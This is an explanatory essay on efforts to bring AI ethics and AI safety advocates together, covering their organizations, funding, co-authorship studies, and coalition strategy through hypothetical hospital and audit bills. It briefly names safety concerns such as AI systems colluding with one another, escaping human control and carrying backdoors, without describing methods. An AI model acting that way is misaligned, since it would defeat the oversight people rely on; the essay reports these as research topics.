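# Bridging efforts and coalitions between AI ethics and AI safety advocates

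## Who are the two sides, and what counts as bringing them together?

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who want to limit the damage that artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability, civil rights and the harms that AI systems already cause, such as a hiring program that marks down women or a false face-recognition match that sends police to the wrong home. People in AI safety work on keeping advanced systems under human control and on preventing catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of that control. They call threats to human survival existential risks. Members of both communities want governments to regulate AI companies, and few in either trust the companies to regulate themselves, but the two have often treated each other as rivals for money, attention and influence over legislators. A bridging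 effort is any deliberate attempt to get the two communities to talk, research, build or campaign together.

The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are imprecise. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which describes the same split, adopts them "for the sake of convenience". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list problems with them. If "safety" means only preventing extinction, it excludes the danger that a biased policing tool poses to the people police stop. "Ethics" doesn't distinguish one side either, since what the living owe to future generations is also an ethical question. The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", are also misleading, because discrimination will persist for decades and systems that escape control could do serious harm within ten years.

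### What each side works on

The two fields' papers differ in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of recourse (a way to contest an automated decision) came up almost only in the ethics papers. The ethics papers also included most of the work on software that manages employees and on data that companies collect without consent. Only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). The safety papers also raised concerns about agents that improve themselves and AI systems that collude with one another.

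Both fields study some of the same subjects, such as how to explain what AI systems do, but for different reasons. An ethics researcher typically asks whether someone turned down by a system can find out why and do something about it. A safety researcher wants to look inside the model to monitor and control it.

The two sides' different choices of topic reflect different views of what is likely to happen. Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the quarrel to a disagreement over whether developers will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Safety advocates generally think they will if the technology keeps advancing, while ethics advocates generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in their values. Safety research leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research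 leans towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. These two differences need not go together, which matters for bridging efforts because new evidence about what AI systems can do might settle the disagreement about likelihood without settling whom to help first.

Each side also has a standing complaint about the other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses the term "distraction argument" for the ethics side's complaint that talk of unlikely disasters pulls talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. The safety side complains that ethics researchers' recommendations are too broad to carry out.

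The two sides also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have two main peer-reviewed conferences, both dating from 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own. They release much of their newest work as preprints, on laboratory websites and in blog posts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, and debate it on forums such as LessWrong.

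### The organizations and their money

The ethics side includes the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded in December 2021 by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. DAIR brings together researchers, organizers and activists in North America, Europe and Africa, and was founded on the belief that AI is not inevitable and its harms are preventable. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, does policy research on commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Data & Society studies how automation affects workplaces and communities, partly through ethnography, the close observation of people at work. Civil-rights groups came to AI from broader agendas. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, lobbies on civil rights and civil liberties across digital technology.

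General-purpose American foundations pay for most of this. DAIR thanked the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center in its launch announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021). The Ford Foundation later gave DAIR $1.1 million for the two years to September 2025. In 2024, Data & Society was awarded $1.4 million over three years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* page. Ten foundations have since promised $500 million over five years to a joint initiative, Humanity AI (Almeida, 2026). The initiative's first round of grants included $500,000 each for AI Now, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and $3 million for a project that Data & Society leads, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

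These groups have different policies on corporate funding. AI Now refuses it. Data & Society has received money from Microsoft in the past, and its policy, stated in *Our Supporters*, is to turn down money that would interfere with its work.

On the safety side, the best-known advocacy group is the Future of Life Institute, which began in 2014. Elon Musk funded its first research grants, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a gift large enough to serve partly as an endowment. The institute takes no money from big technology companies or AI developers. Its *Finances* lists $46.2 million in spending for 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, does research and trains newcomers to the field. It also wrote a statement on extinction risk that more than 700 AI researchers and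 public figures signed.

The Center for AI Safety grew with grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to figure out how to do the most good with a given sum. The grants were $5.16 million, then $4.03 million, and a final $1.87 million, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) describes as about one more year of support. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, works closely with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who have given away more than $5 billion across many causes, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

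Other safety groups get money from the same small group of donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is one of the oldest of these groups, and the largest recent donors on its *Top Contributors* list are Open Philanthropy, with $15.9 million, and Buterin, with $5.4 million. The Long-Term Future Fund supported smaller projects. EA Funds reported that it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until its managers decided to close it.

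Ethics groups get their money mainly from foundations that work more broadly on rights and inequality, and safety groups get theirs mainly from technology fortunes. Ethics advocates have long said that the safety side is richer, and the figures partly support this. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute alone spent more than five times the $8 million that Humanity AI gave out in its first round. The comparison is rough because Humanity AI's ten foundations also make their own grants, and most of the $500 million has yet to arrive.

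Encode fits badly on either list. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15 as a network of student volunteers. Under its earlier name, Encode Justice, it set out to "encode justice and safety" into technology. Today it warns of bioweapons, harm to children, lost liberties and AI that escapes human control. Its best-known victories are state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, so people usually class it as an AI safety group. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, but also the Archewell Foundation and a fund for young people's activism on technology.

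### How the quarrel became public

Specialists had argued about this for years before outsiders noticed. In December 2020 Gebru left Google in what DAIR calls an ouster. The dispute was with an employer rather than with AI safety, but at DAIR's launch a year later Gebru complained that people had raised AI to "a superhuman level" and come to think it beyond their control. Many safety experts were moving the opposite way, and in 2022, according to *Measuring the Machine*, they were comparing the danger of coming systems to that of the atomic bomb. The disagreement reached a large audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems and ethics researchers objected that it overlooked harms already under way. Newspapers and social media posts described a split. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic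 of the industry, rejected the word "schism" in a post excerpted by OODA Loop, because the word implies a whole that broke apart and Bender saw no sign that there had ever been one.

Bristow and colleagues also dispute this story, but on the grounds that there were never just two sides. Plenty of people hold a mixture of positions, such as someone who thinks that AI companies have too much power over democracy and also that their systems will soon do most paid work. Others fit neither description, such as computer-security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, people in poorer countries with concerns of their own, and "accelerationists" who want AI built faster. The divide doesn't follow party politics either, because the left and the right are each split over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. The labels are still useful, because the conferences, organizations and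 donors behind them are real and largely separate, and the two groups of researchers seldom write papers together. But the labels don't cover everyone, and many of the people who later worked to bring the groups together had never clearly belonged to either.

### What a bridge can join, and what form it can take

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that "bridging" can mean three things. The first is connecting communities by bringing people into the same institutions and networks, as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a young professional body, attempts to do. The second is trying to reconcile worldviews, the moral and political values that lead people to rank harms differently. The third is finding research problems that both fields need to solve, such as whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. People can work on that question without changing their minds about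 extinction or racial justice.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for joining the two fields' problems. They think merging the communities or their worldviews may be impossible, because the fields set priorities and raise money so differently, and may not be desirable, because separate lines of inquiry can catch different things. They do expect shared problems to draw the communities closer over time. That seems plausible for researchers, but political coalitions can form without them. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Revanur described conservatives, bereaved mothers, actors and AI safety researchers who together resisted a federal override of state AI laws. These groups had no research problem in common and, in Revanur's words, "very different terminal goals".

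Bringing the two sides together takes more than including both in the same conference or project. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for conferences where the two sides hold parallel panels and never engage with each other, and for projects where one team works on fairness, another works on controlling the model, and nobody asks how the two interact. This arrangement avoids conflict and can present a united front to regulators, but it also makes co-optation easy, where one group adopts the other's language without changing its own priorities.

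Bridging efforts also differ in how much they require of the people who join. A joint statement requires only a signature. Bristow and colleagues mention several that drew a wide range of signers, including letters on non-consensual deepfakes and on legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. A campaign takes staff time, money and favors over months or years, and its members have to keep agreeing while opponents try to divide them. The term "coalition" makes sense only at this point, because it means separate organizations that coordinate action toward a shared demand while keeping their own aims. A lasting institution, such as a professional association or a permanent research program, needs a budget, staff, and a reason for people to come back after the current dispute ends.

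### How to tell whether a coalition held

Announcements are a poor guide to whether an alliance has worked, because alliances tend to look healthy when they begin. It is more useful to ask whether the members stayed, whether their shared demand survived bargaining, and whether anything changed in law, company practice or research.

A coalition held if its members stayed, its demand survived, and they acted together more than once. Whether it changed anything is a separate question, and the answer can differ. Revanur's account shows why the first two conditions belong together. Revanur told Qureshi that the companies and officials who wanted to override state laws never managed to offer terms that would "get anyone to peel". An opponent who cannot beat a coalition will try to draw one member away with a deal, which usually requires dropping some part of the demand that matters most to another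 member.

Suppose a civil-rights group, a nurses' union and an AI safety nonprofit all testify for a state bill that would require every company selling AI to public hospitals to submit its product to outside testers and publish the results. The civil-rights group suspects that the software used to decide which patients doctors see first ranks Black patients too low. The union does not want nurses to be blamed for a program's mistakes. The nonprofit wants outside testing to become ordinary law before far more powerful systems arrive, and has no particular interest in hospitals.

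Then the vendors offer the bill's author a trade in which the bill keeps the tests for security and reliability but drops the tests for bias. The nonprofit would still get its precedent, and the union would get most of what it wants. If those two accept, the coalition has failed, even if the bill passes. Suppose they refuse, and all three groups instead agree to give small vendors two extra years to comply. The demand is a little weaker, but it has survived because each group still gets what it came for. If the groups return together a year after the bill becomes law to ask for money to hire the testers, it is fair to say that the coalition held.

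We don't yet know whether it changed much. If the hospitals ignore the test reports and keep buying the same software, the coalition will have changed the law but not hospital practice. If the governor had vetoed the bill and all three groups had returned the next winter with the same demand, the coalition would have held together without yet changing the law.

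## How separate are the two research communities?

The split is easiest to measure in research papers, because they list their authors and anyone can check whether they discuss the other field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first released in December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller counted who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether researchers in one field take up the other's arguments. Both pairs concluded that the fields are far apart. They are right that joint work is rare, but some of their most dramatic figures are weaker evidence of the split than they seem.

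### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were large, general ones on machine learning or natural language processing, and three specialized in ethics or trustworthy systems. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact" and "predictive policing". Because the search returned many irrelevant papers, they used a language model to discard those whose main contribution was not in safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

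They then labeled each paper by its vocabulary. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety (2,874), those with only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609). They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers taken together.

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it is measured as the share of ties that join two people from the same group. Suppose five of a network's ten ties join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join a researcher from each field. Eight of the ten ties are within a field, so homophily is 80%. Each field's own figure is lower because the two cross-field ties count in both fields' totals. Five of the seven ties involving a safety researcher are within safety, or 71%, and three of the five involving an ethics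 researcher are within ethics, or 60%.

In the co-authorship network, homophily (the share of ties within a field) was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The two groups are similar in size, so only about half of ties would be within a field if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field. Researchers clearly prefer their own side, and the result held up when Roytburg and Miller compared it with randomized versions of the network.

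### The people in the middle

The 83.1% figure seems to leave out many people. Roytburg and Miller restricted the network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics, and 2,328 (51%) were mixed. But the three homophily figures are consistent with each other only if every tie joins people from the two pure groups, so the calculation must either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. How mixed authors are treated can change the result a lot. If the ten-tie network gained four more ties, each between a mixed author and someone in a pure group, only eight of the fourteen ties would be within a field, and homophily would drop from 80% to 57%.

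On the other hand, 51% probably overstates the share of researchers who work in both fields. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so anyone who uses both words counts as mixed, whatever they think about extinction or racial justice. People who publish more also have more chances to use a word from the other list. Among all 20,690 authors, including those with a single paper, only 18% were mixed.

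Even a modest number of such people could help a bridging effort. Bristow and colleagues borrow the term "surprising validators" for people whose views cut across the usual groupings and who can therefore explain each group to the other.

### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. To test this, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors carried 88.1% of these paths. (The abstract that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but their results count authors.)

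Nearly all of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general, where a few prolific people have written with very many others, so it is little evidence that the bridge between the two camps is especially fragile. Roytburg and Miller tested this by keeping the network as it was and assigning the safety and ethics labels at random. The top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths, 1.7 points less than with the real labels. That difference is statistically significant but small.

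The evidence for fragility has the same weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths carried by the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels it fell from 86.4% to 47.5%, and in a network with randomly rewired ties it fell from 77.0% to 18.3%. By this measure, the real network held up slightly better than the random ones. The homophily figure is better evidence that central authors matter, since it rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when 400 of them were removed. The best-connected researchers seem to write across the divide more than others do.

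The distances between researchers also only partly fit a picture of two camps. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% under random labels, so the divide is real. But ethics researchers were connected to each other slightly less often (15.0% of pairs) than to safety researchers, while 23.6% of safety–safety pairs were connected. Ethics research may be more scattered because it grew out of several disciplines, from critical theory to the study of algorithmic bias.

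### What counts as safety research

The size of the gap also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, rechecked 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified, using a narrower definition of safety that covered misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. They agreed with 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. Most of the papers whose safety label they rejected were about making ordinary systems reliable or machine learning in general.

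Neither definition is wrong, and many researchers count reliability as safety. But counting it that way means that much of the separation in *Mind the Gap!* is between people who study fairness and engineers who, for example, stop an image classifier from failing on blurry pictures. Many of these engineers may have no view on the quarrel between ethics and safety.

Silva and Oduro also ran their own, larger survey, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Under their narrower definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics, which had 1,213. Most papers in both fields appeared at the general conferences, including about two-thirds of the ethics papers and 97% of the safety papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the survey.

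Although the two fields share a venue, their papers address different concerns. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and the safety figure barely changed as the field grew. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Some of this gap results from Silva and Oduro's classification rules, which assign most research on social bias to ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of label, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem. The rest included studies showing that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English.

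Conference papers also contain very little of the work safety advocates are known for. Silva and Oduro found just 28 papers whose main subject was control, deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of that work is published as preprints and blog posts, so a study of conferences will largely miss it.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly avoided this problem by collecting safety papers from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and research groups, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The groups also include Google Research and Meta, and some of the papers cover subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as how a robot can touch objects safely.

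They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the authors address the other field's positions and arguments. Integration is how far they bring the two fields' concerns into a single framework. Treating scores of 1 and 2 as low, and 3 and 4 as high, gives four modes:

- **Disengagement** (low on both): the authors work within their own field and at most mention the other in passing.
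- **Compartmentalized coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the authors combine both fields' concerns without engaging with the other field's arguments.
- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the authors argue against the other field's view of the problem.
- **Critical bridging** (high on both): the authors take the other field's arguments seriously and work on a problem that belongs to both.

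Of the 3,555 papers, 19 had no full text available. The rest divided as follows.

| Mode | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The papers counted as disengaged, 95.4% of the total, mostly just don't discuss the other field. A safety researcher who studies privacy, or an ethics researcher who studies how to train a model on human feedback, gets the lowest engagement score unless they discuss the other field as a field, and most technical papers have no reason to do that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't report how often researchers in other neighboring fields, such as economics and sociology, discuss each other's positions, which would help put the figure in context. Only 32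 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, were confrontational.

### How reliable are the scores?

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of them themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasoning and changed their own score if they found the reasoning justified. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and 163 papers remained in the rare modes.

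The first pair of numbers better reflects how hard these judgments are, because the humans had seen the model's arguments by the second round. The check also covered the smallest share of papers in the largest group, those the model called disengaged. If 2% of that group were actually bridging papers, the model would have missed about 67, more than the 59 it found, and a sample of 100 is too small to rule that out. Bridging is surely uncommon, but its exact share is uncertain.

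### Ethics researchers argue, safety researchers add

Most papers in each field don't mention the other. About 40% of safety papers refer to ethics research at least once, while 25% of ethics papers refer to safety research. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers. Some ethics researchers argue, for example, that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

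Compartmentalized coexistence, in which a paper lists the other field's concerns without taking up the arguments behind them, is twice as common in safety papers as in ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that this may reflect recent calls for a more sociotechnical approach to safety, one that considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Critical bridging is also more common in safety papers, but mainly because more of them mention ethics at all. Among papers that mention the other field, the bridging rates are similar, at 4.8% for ethics papers and 5.4% for safety papers.

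Safety researchers are not necessarily the more cooperative side, since an ethics researcher could reasonably prefer an open argument to a polite mention. Ethics researchers who criticize safety research also know its subject matter. In confrontational ethics papers, 30% of the topics came from the safety field's list, compared with 17% in disengaged ethics papers and 39% in those that build bridges.

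### Where the fields meet

The two communities' work overlaps most directly on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 30% each of bridging and confrontational papers, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging researchers tend to apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as using a technique for training a model on written principles to explore whose principles it should follow. Their critics reply that values are too varied and contested to combine into a single target.

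The fields also overlap on transparency and governance, though researchers in one often don't discuss the other. Researchers in both use autoencoders, neural networks that compress data into simpler patterns. Ethics researchers use them to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to find concepts people can recognize. On governance, both groups worry about weak international coordination, but ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is liable for harm, while safety researchers mostly want systems to be technically reliable.

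The two fields hardly meet on technical robustness, a system's ability to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with it, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers do. Yet a protection that one field wants can undermine something the other cares about. Besides the toxicity filters that penalize some dialects, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They call for systematic research on how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

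They see an even larger opportunity in testing. Of the 163 papers in the rare modes, about three-quarters of those from each field address what evidence a safety claim needs. For example, a safety researcher may find that a probe meant to detect truthfulness is detecting the word "not". Ethics researchers similarly complain that benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to.

Outright disagreement was rare even in these papers. A second language model recorded 1,254 positions that their authors took on particular risks and remedies. Of these, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, most of the rest accepted it with conditions, and only 1.4% rejected it. Nobody compared these labels with independent human judgments, so the percentages are rough. The two fields' papers also seem to be becoming more alike, mainly because safety papers are moving closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh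 caution that AI writing tools may explain some of this by making everyone's prose more similar.

### Why papers are a poor guide to advocacy

Most people who campaign on AI never publish a conference paper, so a map of co-authors omits parents' groups, nurses' unions and student networks such as Encode. It can also miss political alliances, such as a civil-rights lawyer and a safety lobbyist working on the same bill for a year, and it doesn't show when co-authors take opposite sides on a bill. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out funding and lobbying, which they think may be the main causes of confrontation, and their data may miss fast-moving arguments on social media and forums such as LessWrong.

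Researchers and advocates also have different incentives. A researcher can ignore the neighboring field for an entire career with little consequence, but an advocate who is five votes short in a legislature can't ignore a group that could deliver them. Advocates can also rely on an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons, without ever discussing each other's worldviews. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably score that as low engagement in a research paper, but it may be enough in a campaign. Bristow and colleagues note that the two sides already support many of the same policy proposals.

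## How can groups that disagree about AI still agree on what to do?

Researchers proposed ways to reconcile the two sides years before the public quarrel of 2023, mainly in four papers published from 2018 to 2021. The earliest paper proposes that both sides unite around a common cause. The latest proposes that they agree on particular policies without having to agree on the reasons, which is easier to achieve but makes the agreement less stable.

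### A common cause, or a clearer disagreement

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) distinguished "presentists", who want attention to go to existing AI, from "futurists", who want it to go to the far more powerful AI that may come later. These groups only partly match AI ethics and AI safety advocates, because presentists include engineers who care about today's systems but not much about their social effects, and futurists include people who want to build human-level AI mainly for the intellectual achievement.

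Baum wanted to divide the field instead into "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. Someone worried about racial bias in prison sentences and someone worried about extinction would then be allies against colleagues who think neither is their job. To illustrate, Baum rewrote part of a 2016 *New York Times* article by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who had called fear of superintelligent machines a distraction from discrimination. In Baum's version, "intellectual triumphalism" about AI distracts from both discrimination and the threat to human survival.

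The new allies would try to make concern for society a normal part of an AI researcher's job. They would also work on technical problems that current and future systems share, such as preventing unintended harm, and get more people who understand AI into government. Baum advised emphasizing near-term issues because researchers and officials already care about them, and expected some people who joined for that reason to become interested in future generations later. Baum thought this would benefit both sides, but an ethics advocate could fairly object that it uses work on discrimination to recruit people for a different cause. The societalist camp would also be so broad that an AI company that promises to benefit humanity could claim to belong. Baum acknowledged that members would still have to argue about which harms come first.

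Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, made the more modest argument that each side has something the other can use. People worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research partnerships, because these could affect the long term. People working on immediate harms could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This is a good reason for the two sides to read each other's work, but they would still have to decide what to do when a legislator has time for only one of their bills.

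In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the trouble because they combine four separate choices: whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones, whether to look at immediate or distant effects, how much uncertainty to accept, and how much to focus on the most extreme harms. All four are matters of degree. Using only two labels makes it easy to overlook questions such as whether today's biased algorithms could make inequality permanent, which would be a distant effect of a current technology.

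The labels also lead people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, argued against him by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two really disagreed about whether working on the problem now was important and feasible.

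Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore asked researchers to say which kind of "long-term" they mean, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and find out why others have different ones. This would clear up misunderstandings like Etzioni's and expose the two sides' real differences over values. Philosophers have long argued about those differences, so a coalition has to act before they are resolved.

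### Agreeing on the measure and not the reasons

Judges also have to decide cases together while disagreeing about justice. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) explains that they do this through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on the result and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper theory open. People can support a law protecting endangered species, for example, because they think we have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might contain a medicine.

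Sunstein's most detailed example is the US Sentencing Commission, which had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted punishments that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

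Sunstein thought such agreements save time and let people avoid attacking each other's deepest convictions. They also make defeat easier to accept, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". Their theory is still respectable and may win the next case.

Conversely, people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Legislators have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing on words like "reasonable" or "feasible" and leaving others to work out what they mean. Sunstein counts this as incompletely theorized too, but it gives a coalition much less to act on. A civil-rights group and an AI safety group could both endorse "responsible AI" without agreeing on anything a company would have to do.

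Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using these agreements in AI policy when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They suggested several subjects, including military AI, disinformation, and the publication of research that others could misuse. On publication, some people worry about criminals and the abuse of vulnerable groups, while others worry about what will happen if developers eventually release very advanced systems openly. Both groups could support norms that make researchers consider misuse before publishing. Stix and Maas noted that activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together on military AI for years.

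They also argued, using historical examples, that policymakers listen more to a united community. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists campaigned against anti-ballistic missile systems and helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms-control treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a public feud in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature. These are only a few chosen cases, and the missile scientists, who shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, seem to have had more theory in common than AI ethics and AI safety advocates do.

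These agreements are also harder for advocates to keep than for judges. Judges have to decide the case and keep working with the same colleagues, while advocates can walk away from a bill and may have donors or members who would prefer that to a compromise.

### An example: outside audits

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require every developer of a frontier model to hire an outside auditor once a year. An ethics group supports it because people who suspect that an AI system has discriminated against them can rarely get the evidence to prove it. A safety group supports it because a developer racing its competitors might release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that its own staff can't control. The two groups can testify together without agreeing on which danger is greater, because both believe a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product.

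The bill requires auditors to examine "significant risks" and leaves a state agency to define the term. After the bill passes, the agency starts writing rules and decides that an audit should take 100 working days, so someone has to choose how to spend them.

The safety group wants the auditors to test the model before release, including internal versions that the public never sees. The ethics group is more interested in having them study what happens after release, such as whether a tenant-screening service built on the model rejects Black applicants more often than similar white ones. Testing the model alone might not reveal that, because the rejections also depend on the service's data and on how landlords use its scores. If each group wants 80 of the 100 days, at least one will get fewer than it wants.

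They also disagree about who should see the results. The ethics group wants the full reports made public, since a rejected tenant can't use a report that only the agency has read. The safety group worries that a full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would teach others to do it, so it wants those findings to go only to the government.

The developers would rather publish nothing, and they can now quote the safety group's argument. They propose that all audit reports stay confidential, and the agency agrees. The safety group still gets nearly everything it wanted, but the people the ethics group represents will never see the results. The two groups had agreed to have audits without agreeing on what the audits were for, so if the safety group accepts the rule, their agreement ends even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

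They could have prevented this by settling more of the details in the bill. It could have reserved 50 days for each kind of test, required full publication of the discrimination results, and required a public summary of the dangerous capabilities, with the details going only to the agency. The groups could also have promised each other to oppose any rule that dropped either half. But every added detail gives some legislator a reason to vote no, and the bill may have passed because its wording was vague. A coalition has to decide how many of its disagreements it can risk leaving until after the vote.

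### Are these agreements too brittle?

Stix and Maas acknowledged that parties who skip their underlying disagreement may not know the limits of their agreement until they reach them. A quick deal can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. A careless deal may settle on vague values. Stix and Maas considered this the worst outcome, because the parties would have stopped debating their principles without agreeing on a policy.

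To avoid vagueness, Stix and Maas proposed tying each agreement to something definite, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. The audit example suggests that naming the tests isn't enough if the parties haven't also decided who sees the results. On the risk of acting too soon, they admitted assuming that the issues are urgent and the debates intractable, and said that others might disagree. That assumption is safer for the dispute about values than for the one about what AI systems will be able to do. They offered no solution to brittleness, and advised both communities to weigh it case by case.

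An agreement can also hide a conflict of power. Sunstein acknowledged that when the Sentencing Commission turned to past practice, it may have carried over the prejudices of past judges. Ethics advocates have good reason to worry about this, because a compromise that looks neutral often leaves existing arrangements in place. Sunstein replies that people should still argue about fundamentals when someone's basic dignity is at stake or when they can't settle the matter otherwise, and that those who lose one decision can win another. The second point is less reassuring outside the courts, which hear new cases all the time. A legislature that has just passed an AI law may not return to the subject for years, and the group with more lobbyists will have more influence over the rules written in the meantime.

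### What researchers know about other movements' coalitions

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews sociological research on alliances among labor unions, environmentalists, feminists, peace groups and many others. It identifies five things that help coalitions form and affect how long they last: social ties, how the member organizations are run, ideology, political threats and opportunities, and resources. Much of the evidence comes from studies of one or a few coalitions, so it can show how an alliance fails but is less useful for estimating how often alliances fail. Researchers also know more about how coalitions form than about whether they win. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* draws on a seven-year study of 1,700 American advocacy coalitions, which was started because there was so little evidence that working in coalition brings exceptional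 success.

A coalition can depend on whether people in one group already know and trust people in the other. When American organizations formed Win Without War to oppose the invasion of Iraq, their past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organizations joined. In Berlin, feminist organizations never joined a strike by day-care workers, partly because nobody in them was close enough to the workers to argue their case. An AI coalition without people who have ties to both groups would probably have to find some before it could do much else.

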